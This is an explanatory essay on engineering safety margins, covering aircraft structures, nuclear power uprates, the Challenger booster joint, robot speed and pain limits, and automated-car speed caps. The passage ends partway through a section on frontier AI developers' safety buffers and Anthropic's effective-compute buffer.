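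In the early 1990s NASA asked structural engineers from all its centres to agree on a minimum safety factor. They settled on 1.4 for metal structures, whether or not the vehicle carried a crew, because a lower factor would have added more risk than the weight saving was worth. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of an aircraft's structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10%.

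Zipay and colleagues also describe how a safety factor of 2.0 spread without anyone deciding that it should. Several space projects had used it for particular structures that they could not easily test. Other engineers adopted the number, and some eventually cited it as a reason not to test at all. Zipay and colleagues consider skipping tests for this reason unacceptable, because a high factor does not help if the designer has misunderstood where the load goes.

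The US Air Force now calls the 1.5 safety factor a "factor of uncertainty". Its bulletin *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)* (2004) responds to a debate over whether unmanned aircraft could use a smaller factor.

### The A380 wing test

Manufacturers of large aircraft must show by test that the structure can carry its ultimate load. Airbus tested the A380 in Toulouse in February 2006, and the wings carried the limit load. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) describes how both wings then cracked at the same moment between the engines, with their tips more than 24 feet above the normal position. They had reached about 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3% short of the ultimate load.

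HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, as saying that the calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load". Airbus was trying to save weight and had aimed for a safety factor of exactly 1.5. Designers under pressure to save weight tend to treat a required minimum as a target, so a small error can put the design below it.

Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, told Flight International that Airbus would not repeat the test. Airbus strengthened the wing instead. According to a magazine report copied into the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*, it added strips to some of the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing, adding 30 kg to each aircraft already built. An Airbus engineer told Kingsley-Jones, a reporter for the same magazine, that Europe's aviation safety agency had approved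 the company's approach and would deal with formal approval during certification. The A380 was later certified to the same standard as other airliners.

In the simple model above, with the limit load three standard deviations from the mean, a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.5 doubles the chance of failure, from 3.4 to 6.8 in a million. Nobody could have detected such a difference once the aircraft was in service. A fixed factor with a compulsory test made the shortfall obvious, and Airbus corrected it before any airline flew the aircraft.

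The test could not show how the wings would age. Airbus had to pay for repairs to cracked A380 wings around 2012. Fortune (2019) reports that regulators proposed ultrasonic inspections after cracks turned up again in aircraft in service.

### The Comet and fatigue

Repeated loads can break metal through fatigue, even when each load is far below the metal's strength. Designers in the 1930s concentrated on static strength, the ability to carry one large load, and gave little or no thought to fatigue (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2015). The de Havilland Comet, which became the first jet airliner in commercial service in 1952, exposed this neglect of fatigue.

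According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the rules of the time required manufacturers to design cabins for twice the normal pressure and test them to 1.33 times normal. De Havilland designed for 2.5 times normal pressure and tested to twice normal. A pressurised cabin also swells slightly on every flight. De Havilland's test cabin went through 16,000 pressure cycles before it cracked, compared with an intended life of 10,000 flights.

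In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. Another broke up near Naples in April after only 900, killing 21. Investigators put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin failed at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those the plane had already made. The nearly square windows concentrated stress at their corners, but de Havilland had calculated only an average stress for the area, which was less than half the strength of the metal.

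The 16,000 cycles were misleading because de Havilland had already used the same cabin to demonstrate a large margin against bursting. Doubling the pressure for that earlier test had permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not been through that test.

A larger static factor usually helps somewhat against fatigue, because thicker metal carries less stress on every flight. But the benefit depends on the stress at the most stressed point, which de Havilland had not measured, so nobody could have worked out the Comet's fatigue life from its factor of 2.5.

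Regulators responded by adding separate fatigue requirements and left the static factor unchanged. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through a strength test. The FAA's presentation *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011) describes how the American rules changed. Before the Comet, designers relied on safe life, which meant preventing cracks or retiring the structure before its fatigue life ran out. For military aircraft, Muller and Schmid report a factor of 4 on the predicted life, so a part expected to last 40,000 flights could be used for 10,000.

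In 1956 US regulators added a second option, fail-safe design, in which other parts of the structure can carry the load if one part cracks. Designers preferred it because it needed no full-scale fatigue test and set no limit on an aircraft's life. In 1977 a fatigue crack caused a Boeing 707 that was designed to be fail-safe to lose part of its tail. From 1978 manufacturers had to show that a cracked structure would stay strong enough until an inspection found the damage, unless inspection was impractical.

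Inspection has limits too, because many small cracks can join up before anyone finds them. After an Aloha Airlines jet had an accident in 1988, regulators and industry agreed that they could not rely on inspection alone to prevent this. The FAA began to require full-scale fatigue tests in 1998. *Crackdown on Fatigue* (Werfelman, 2011) reports that the FAA completed years of work on ageing airliners with a further rule in 2011. Manufacturers now have to state how long their fatigue evidence remains valid for each type of aircraft, and airlines have to include that limit in their maintenance programmes.

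## How reactor upgrades and the Space Shuttle used up their margins

ASME's committee knowingly gave up some margin when it lowered the safety factor for pressure vessels, and it drew on technical reports to do so. Owners of US nuclear plants also reduce margins openly when they apply to run their reactors at higher power. On the Space Shuttle, however, managers and engineers kept accepting damage to a seal because earlier flights had survived it, and they used up the margin without anyone proposing to reduce it.

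### Three kinds of power uprate

A nuclear plant's licence limits how much heat its reactor may produce. An owner who wants to raise the limit must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a power uprate and show that the plant would still cope with a list of possible accidents. Plants often have room for an increase because, according to an NRC fact sheet, US reactors are designed with excess capacity.

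The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* divides uprates into three categories. A measurement uncertainty recapture uprate is less than 2% and relies on measuring the reactor's power more precisely. A stretch uprate is typically up to 7% and stays within the plant's design capacity. An extended uprate is usually larger and tends to require new equipment, such as turbines. The extended uprates in the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* range from 6.3% to 20%.

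The NRC has approved 172 uprates since 1977. Together they added 24,089 megawatts of heat, or about 8,030 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of eight large reactors. The latest listed approval dates from November 2021, and the NRC's *Powering Up* still gives the total as 172 in 2026. It also announces much shorter target times for reviewing applications. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 32 applications expected between 2026 and 2032, 20 of them for extended uprates.

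### The 2% for measurement error

The smallest power uprates use up a 2% margin that dates from 1974. The margin was part of the analysis of an accident in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The nuclear reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, and the emergency cooling system has to flood the core before the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, exceeds the US limit of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Under the standard method, owners had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, since operators might exceed the licensed power slightly without knowing it.

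Operators calculate a reactor's power from the flow and temperature of the water that carries its heat away. Most plants measured the flow with a venturi, a narrow section of pipe where the drop in pressure shows how fast the water is moving. By the late 1990s some owners wanted to use ultrasonic meters, which time pulses of sound through the water and are more accurate. The NRC changed the rule in *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000). An owner who shows that the measurement error is small enough may now assume less than 102%, but not less than 100%. Other owners must still use 102%, the default in the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*.

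Suppose a reactor is licensed to produce 3,000 megawatts of heat, and its owner has shown that the emergency cooling would work in an accident that began at 3,060. With a new meter that is accurate to within 0.6%, the owner can apply for a licence of about 3,042 megawatts, because 3,042 plus 0.6% is about 3,060. This is an uprate of 1.4%, a typical size for this category. The accident analysis still assumes 3,060 megawatts, and the reactor is no more likely than before to exceed that power.

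The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, went further and argued that a lower chance of exceeding the analysed power made a plant safer overall. The NRC disagreed, saying that a plant that used the better meter to run at higher power might lose some safety margin in other ways, though probably only slightly. It estimated that each extra 1% of power before the accident would make the cladding about 15 °F hotter, so an uprate of 1.4% would add about 21 °F. Experiments since 1974 had suggested that the other cautious assumptions in the calculation overstated the peak temperature by hundreds of degrees. The NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described the change as a reduction in conservatism that owners had requested.

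The NRC also searched its records for the origin of the 2% and could not find it. A 1973 staff draft said the margin was for instrumentation error. The final rule said it was for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that it covered something else too, but nobody had recorded why the wording changed or why the figure was 2%. The NRC asked the public whether the margin had any other purpose and, when nobody named one, concluded that it was for measurement error alone. That may well be right, but the replies were weak evidence because they came from four utilities, the trade association and a company that made the new meters.

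The NRC insisted that owners act, for instance by lowering the power, if they discover that the measurement error is larger than the analysis assumed. The trade association wanted owners to be able to offset such an error against other cautious assumptions in the same calculation, but the NRC refused to allow this piecemeal. In January 2004 the NRC approved an increase from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. The owner then learned that the plant's ultrasonic meter might not be accurate enough, and in May the NRC restored the old limit before the plant had used the new one. An AI developer with better tests could make a similar case for a smaller safety buffer if the buffer covers only errors in testing and the developer is willing to widen it again.

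### The steam dryers at Quad Cities

Extended uprates put more stress on the whole plant, including parts that the accident analysis barely covers. The two reactors at Quad Cities in Illinois boil water inside the reactor vessel. A large metal structure above each core, called a steam dryer, removes droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. In December 2001 the NRC allowed each reactor to raise its heat output from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts, an increase of 17.8%.

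Unit 2 began running at the higher power in March 2002. In June a cover plate broke off its dryer, and the steam swept pieces down the main pipe. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), a group critical of uprates, reports that a fragment travelled past both valves that isolate the reactor and reached the turbine building. Exelon, the plant's owner, fitted thicker plates with stronger welds. The next spring Unit 2's steam became too wet again, and inspectors found cracks about 90 inches long and several broken braces.

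Unit 1 had the same problem that autumn. A piece of its dryer about 6.5 by 9 inches was missing, according to the NRC's *Additional Flow-Induced Vibration Failures After a Recent Power Uprate* (2004). Exelon could not find the piece and concluded that it was at the bottom of the reactor vessel. In March 2004, after about eight months at the higher power, inspectors found new cracks in Unit 2's repaired dryer, according to the NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon*.

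The failures came from metal fatigue. A reactor that produces more power sends more steam through the same pipes, so the steam moves faster and shakes the metal harder. The forces from turbulent flow grow roughly with the square of its speed, so steam moving 17.8% faster pushes about 39% harder. Resonance can make the increase much larger. Engineers later traced the strongest vibration at Quad Cities to steam flowing past the short pipes that lead to the relief valves, which produced a tone the way air does when blown across the neck of a bottle. Such a tone can go from faint to violent with a slight increase in steam speed, so Exelon could learn little about the new power level from years of quiet running at the old one.

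Exelon and the NRC had examined the main safety equipment in detail, but the dryer has no safety function, and the NRC acknowledged that such parts had received less attention. Exelon concluded from its own investigation, which the Union of Concerned Scientists quotes, that the root cause was a lack of industry experience with dryers failing from this kind of vibration. There was little precedent. A letter from the NRC's advisory committee cites uprates of 6.3% at Monticello, 8% at Hatch and 15.3% at Duane Arnold, and the NRC had approved the Duane Arnold uprate only six weeks before it approved the one at Quad Cities.

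It is less clear how dangerous the failures were. The NRC thought it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown. But the vibration had also damaged a part with a safety function, a relief valve on Unit 1, and the NRC pointed out that a plant may depend more heavily on such valves at higher power.

Exelon began checking the moisture in the steam daily for early signs of dryer damage. In 2005 it replaced both dryers with a stronger design. Wellstein and Waal (2005), in *Quad Cities Units 1 and 2 Replacement Steam Dryer Analysis*, calculated the stresses and fatigue at the uprated power. Engineers checked their computer model by testing how a new dryer vibrated, according to documents released by the NRC (2005). Exelon later changed the relief-valve pipes to suppress the resonance. The new dryers increased the margin against fatigue and the changed pipes reduced the load, without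 requiring the plant to give up the higher power.

### The Shuttle's booster joint

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas.

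Morton Thiokol built the Space Shuttle's boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center from stacked steel segments. At each joint, a rim on one segment fitted into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings sealed the gap, the second as a backup, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. When the rocket ignited, the rising pressure was meant to push the first ring tightly into the gap.

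In 1977 Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case was strong enough not to burst, but instruments showed that the pressure had opened the joint by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol had calculated that the pressure would close the joint. As with the Comet's cabin, a margin against bursting did not show that there was a margin against another kind of failure.

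Engineers at Marshall objected to the design at once. In a January 1979 memo, also signed by a superior, the engineer Leon Ray called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". NASA accepted larger O-rings and thicker shims (thin metal strips that tighten the fit) but kept the basic design. In 1980 it listed the joint as having a working backup, though it noted in the same entry that the second ring might not seal once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. Marshall reclassified the joint as having no backup in December 1982, and three months later NASA waived its requirement for one. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in nearly all cases.

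### Three values for the same safety factor

The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. More erosion occurred from 1984 onward. Thiokol calculated that the erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and showed in a laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted this as a safety margin and kept flying.

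The size of the margin depended on which numbers a manager chose. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. The worst erosion in this type of joint had been 0.053 inches, so he called the margin a factor of two and a half. Mulloy agreed when Alton Keel of the commission's staff replied that NASA had approved flights by comparing 0.095 inches with a predicted maximum of 0.090, a margin of about 5%.

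A flight in April 1985 undermined both figures. In a booster's nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, leaving only the second ring to hold back the gas. Dividing 0.125 by 0.171 gives a factor of 0.73. Mulloy explained that the predicted maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other joints too.

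NASA blamed the failure on the leak test, in which the pressure was so low that the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. It raised the pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. But the test also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Damage to the nozzle rings had already risen from 12% of flights to 56% when NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100, and at 200 it rose to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could cause erosion but accepted this to be sure that the rings sealed at the start.

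### Feynman's objection

Before Challenger's last flight, officials had to explain why the O-ring erosion on a January 1985 flight was acceptable. The erosion had gone a third of the way to the centre of the ring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut all the way to the centre, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected this claim in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report.

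Feynman compared the O-ring to a beam in a bridge. An engineer might design the beam to carry three times the expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If the expected load cracks the beam a third of the way through, it has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not meant to erode at all, so there was no intended amount of erosion from which to calculate a safety factor.

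Engineers do sometimes accept damage, such as small cracks in an aircraft between inspections, but to do so they need to know how fast the cracks grow. Nobody knew what made the O-ring damage less severe on one flight and worse on the next, so Feynman saw no reason why the next erosion couldn't be three times as deep.

The mathematical model was too imprecise to supply the missing knowledge. It treated erosion as proportional to heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others were half of it, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. A 5% margin is far too small when the data vary that much.

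Feynman also noted that gas could get past a ring that had hardly eroded. Cold made this more likely, because cold rubber is stiff and slow to follow the metal as a joint opens. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100 °F kept contact with the metal, one at 75 °F lost it for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50 °F had not regained it after ten minutes. The experiments with cut rings could not reveal this problem because they measured how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal.

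The night before the launch, managers looked at a chart that showed only the flights with damaged rings, and they saw no link between damage and temperature. With the other flights included, rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63 °F or below and on three of the twenty at 66 °F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31 °F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate for mature designs and that special care might get the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011, so the engineers' estimate was much closer than the managers'.

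### Engine power above 100%

The Shuttle's main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman found that their safety rules had also become weaker. The engines normally ran at 104% of their rated power, and NASA planned to use 109% for heavier payloads. Engineers believed that turbine blades in a fuel pump would crack about twice as quickly at 109% as at 104%, so cutting power by about 5% would double the time before a blade cracked. If blade life follows an inverse power law, as capacitor life does, the exponent is about 15, compared with 3 and 5 in the capacitor examples. This would be an unusually large benefit from derating, but Feynman noted that nobody had studied the uncertainty in the twofold figure.

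The original rule for the engines apparently required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to use the engine. NASA first applied the rule to separate components instead of whole engines. Later it limited the blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at 109%, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. The original factor of 2 would have limited them to about 690 seconds. Defenders of the longer limit pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

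Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a cracked one. Feynman conceded that they might be right, since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken. NASA could reasonably have based a limit on the time between a crack and a break, but it would first have needed to measure that time and set a new factor for it. Instead, it kept the old rule in name and changed what counted as a failure.

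### How the damage became acceptable

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they had got away with it before. After the nozzle joint failed in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission found that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

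The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time the rings showed unexpected damage, engineers treated it as a risk, analysed it, found reasons to accept it, and recommended another flight. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule encouraged it, and so did the loss of detail as information went up the hierarchy. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of cold was cut for the most senior review to one page that did not mention temperature.

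The sociologist Charles Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that Vaughan had put culture in the place of power. He thought managers under pressure had overruled engineers who understood the danger. Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence fits this view. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure in one of the main joints could cost lives. That December another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, formally proposed closing the erosion problem before anyone had solved it, and later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." On the eve of the launch, Thiokol advised in writing against flying below 53 °F. Its managers then reversed the advice, though its engineers continued to object.

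Vaughan's account better explains the years before that night. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing on the erosion. They called the lack of a good second seal the most critical problem but still concluded that it was safe to keep flying. By then, many of the people who knew the joint best had accepted a good deal of damage. Her account explains the final night's decision less well, because the engineers did treat the cold as a new danger and their managers overruled them.

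## Speed limits on robots and automated cars

The margins on boilers, aircraft and rocket seals protect a machine from loads that could break it. Operators run robots and automated cars more slowly or gently than they could go when people are nearby, to avoid injuring them. In the bookshelf example, the load would be the machine's force and the strength would be that of the human body. Researchers have measured part of that strength by pressing on volunteers until they felt pain.

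### 250 millimetres per second

Factory robots usually work at full speed behind fences. When someone goes inside to teach a robot its movements with a handheld control, the robot has to run slowly. ISO 10218-2, the international standard for installing industrial robots, requires a reduced-speed function. According to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety, the 2025 edition lets the reduced speed vary with the application but caps it at 250 mm per second. By default, this function must meet a stricter reliability grade than the emergency stop. The limit does not cover all manual work, because the companion standard for the robots themselves also has requirements for a manual high-speed mode, according to ANSI, the US standards institute.

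If a worker needs half a second to react, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 125 mm in that time, while one moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre. The slower arm also hits with much less energy. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so 10 kg of moving metal carries 20 joules at 2 metres per second and about 0.3 joules at 250 mm per second. The speed limit does less to prevent crushing, since a slow arm can still trap a hand against a table if its motor keeps pushing.

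### Limits based on pain

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, described four ways to make this safe. The Robot Report notes that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 now includes that specification's requirements for robots in collaborative use.

One of the four methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot slows or stops as they approach. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, and the robot needs half a second to detect them and stop. In that time the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm at most 0.5, so the robot must begin to react when they are at least 1.3 metres apart, a distance that can be shorter if the arm moves more slowly.

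Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but caps how hard the robot may press or strike each part of the body. To find suitable caps, the University of Mainz tested 100 people for DGUV, the German association of accident insurers. The researchers fixed each volunteer in position and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the body, steadily raising the load. They tested each point three times, for a total of 8,700 measurements. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as the moment when a growing sense of pressure first becomes pain.

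The pain threshold varies between people and in the same person over time, so the tests produced a distribution for each point on the body. Whoever sets the limit has to choose where in that distribution to put it. If the thresholds at one spot on the hand averaged 200 newtons with a standard deviation of 50, contact at a limit of 200 would hurt half of all people, and contact at a limit of 100 would hurt about 2%. This makes the benefit of the limit unusually easy to state, at least for pain.

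The limits in ISO/TS 15066 had weaker support than this suggests. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later study of volunteers, describes most of them as preliminary because they rested on unverified data from a literature survey. The Mainz tests also applied pressure slowly, which imitates clamping but not a blow from a moving robot. According to 2019 slides from the research institute Fraunhofer IFF, the pressure limits for impacts were derived from the clamping limits with a scaling factor, and the rules allowed no impacts to the head or neck.

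Researchers have since filled in much of the missing data. In follow-up tests, DGUV (2019) clamped and struck volunteers, raising the load until they felt slight pain, and concluded that it had enough data for verified limits at every body location in the specification. A Korean clinical trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, also measured pain from impacts.

Even with better data, it would remain unclear whether pain is the right thing to measure. KAN (2014), a German commission on workplace safety standards, argued that standards should classify injuries by the measured stress on the body, since pain is only an effect of that stress. This would make the limits less subjective, but KAN also reported that no physical quantity gave useful limits for every part of the body and every kind of load. Pain is probably a good substitute as long as it comes well before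 injury. The size of the gap between pain and injury was much less certain in 2019, when Fraunhofer IFF described its work on the onset of injury as a pilot study. If the gap is large, the limits make robots slower than they need to be.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

Engineers classify automated cars by level. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain situations but must take over when the car signals (Knauth 2026, *Autofahren der Zukunft*). The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted the first binding international rule for Level 3, UN Regulation 157, in June 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally capped the speed of these systems at 60 km/h.

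The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). Four months earlier, Germany had proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, show that most of the countries that spoke were fairly supportive. Switzerland objected because it was still revising its traffic rules on the assumption of a 60 km/h cap, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal. A working group then spent more than a year on the details, and the forum adopted the higher cap in June 2022.

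The session reports contain no accident figures. Wessling (2022), in *UN allows autonomous vehicles to drive up to 130 km/h*, reports that the amendment built on countries' experience since 2020, but Mercedes-Benz had only just begun selling its Level 3 system in Germany, so countries had little experience with it. ASME's committee had at least seen pressure vessels run for years with a smaller safety factor before it made the change permanent.

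The forum relied instead on extra technical requirements. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), ties a car's top speed to how far ahead its sensors can reliably see, assuming that it brakes at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²). The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice that rate. For a two-tonne car, the figures are:

| Speed | Kinetic energy | Braking distance | Required detection range | Time left before braking |
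|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 278 kJ | 28 m | 46 m | 1.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 772 kJ | 77 m | 90 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 1,304 kJ | 130 m | 150 m | 0.5 s |

Going from 60 to 130 km/h multiplies both the kinetic energy and the braking distance by 4.7. The required detection range only triples, so the time the system has to recognise an obstacle and apply the brakes falls by half, to about half a second. The higher cap therefore reduced the original rule's safety margin, although half a second may be plenty for a computer, and most cars can brake harder than 5 m/s² on a dry road.

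A lower speed matters most when the sensors detect an obstacle late. Suppose they first detect one at 60 metres and the car needs half a second to begin braking. At 60 km/h the car stops after 36 metres, but at 130 km/h it is still travelling at about 107 km/h when it hits the obstacle.

The regulation makes a similar distinction for pedestrians. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting someone who walks across its path in plain view. At higher speeds, it only has to use strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. Pedestrians should be rare on these roads. The number of additional deaths the higher cap would cause depends on how rare they are and how steeply the risk of death rises with impact speed. The session reports contain no estimate of either.

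In bad conditions the car has to slow down further. If a wet road allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car that sees 150 metres ahead and reacts in half a second can stop in time from about 103 km/h, so it may not drive at 130 km/h. A French delegate pointed out during the negotiations that tyres vary in performance and that owners replace them, which makes the true braking rate harder to know. A limit that changes with conditions can be less wasteful than a fixed one, but it depends on the car judging its own sensors and brakes correctly.

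### What carmakers did with the higher limit

A car approved under the amended rule may drive itself at up to 130 km/h, but carmakers have made little use of this. BMW kept its system's limit at 60 km/h. Mercedes received German approval for 95 km/h at the end of 2024, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. The same article reports that both companies have since dropped the option from their updated flagship saloons. BMW, which had charged €6,000 for it, cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs. Mercedes is now working on a future Level 3 system for up to 130 km/h, according to WardsAuto.

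BMW and Mercedes have both turned to Level 2 systems in the meantime. BMW's allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h (S&P Global Mobility, 2026), and Mercedes plans to introduce hands-free motorway driving in Germany and the United States from the end of 2026. The car can therefore go faster when a person is supposed to be watching. Whether this is safer than a slower car whose driver isn't watching depends on how well people monitor a system when they rarely have to intervene.

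The same UN forum also adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027 and will require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audits and keep monitoring the cars in use.

### Hazards from slow vehicles

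An obvious objection to holding automated cars far below the speed of other traffic is that a slow vehicle can endanger the faster traffic behind it. Under the lane-change rules in Regulation 157, for example, a non-urgent lane change should not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never shrink below the distance the automated car travels in one second. If the approaching driver is doing 130 km/h and starts braking after 1.4 seconds, the automated car needs a gap of about 44 metres at 110 km/h and about 107 metres at 60 km/h.

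The old cap of 60 km/h probably caused few such conflicts, because drivers had little reason to switch the system on unless traffic was already slow. Stopping is a bigger concern. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car has to stop by itself, and a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous. Any system approved for more than 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes by itself while stopping, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

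Cautious braking, even when light, can also lead to an emergency stop several cars back if each following car exaggerates the speed changes of the one in front. Engineers call this string instability. The regulation requires cars to restore a safe following distance without harsh braking, partly to prevent it.

Automated lane changes carry their own risks. The motorcyclists' federation FEMA, in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), insisted that motorcycle safety must be the highest priority when cars change lanes by themselves at high speed. The UN forum later narrowed its permission for ordinary automated lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle, through a supplement listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2025).

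### Halving Cruise's fleet

Regulators can also limit how many automated vehicles are on the road. On 10 August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, and the taxi's passenger went to hospital, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). Another Cruise car had got stuck in wet concrete earlier that week.

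The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated. TTNews' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes* reports that Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. In IoT World Today's *Cruise to Cut Self-Driving Taxi Fleet in Half After Crashes*, Cruise says that the fire truck was in the oncoming lane and had gone through a red light, and that the taxi detected the danger and braked but could not avoid the collision.

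Halving the number of cars should roughly halve the number of collisions, but each remaining car is as likely to crash per mile as before, and its crashes are just as severe. A lower speed limit, by contrast, gives every car more time to stop. A cap on the number of tasks a software agent may carry out would likewise leave each task as risky as before. The fire truck collision happened shortly after 10 p.m., when the new rules still allowed the larger fleet. Cruise stopped its driverless service later that year over California's safety concerns, which left little time to measure the effect of the smaller fleet.

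## Safety buffers in AI developers' policies and in European rules

Regulation 157 limits an automated car to speeds at which it can stop within the range of its sensors. Similarly, AI developers training a more capable model need to notice a dangerous ability early enough to stop before the model fully has it. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the size of its safety buffer as a number, but it withdrew the number a year later.

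### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for signs that they are approaching a threshold. If the safeguards are not ready in time, many policies require the developer to delay release or stop training.

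METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that have them. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. The nine policy elements that METR compares do not include a safety buffer.

Developers need a buffer because they cannot test a model continuously. Anthropic (2023) explained in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that thorough tests take a long time and probably require extra training. A developer might therefore learn only weeks later that a model had passed a threshold. To prevent this, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at a level of ability slightly below the one it was worried about.

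### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer triples the computation and finds a method that makes each unit twice as useful, effective compute rises sixfold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through metrics such as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

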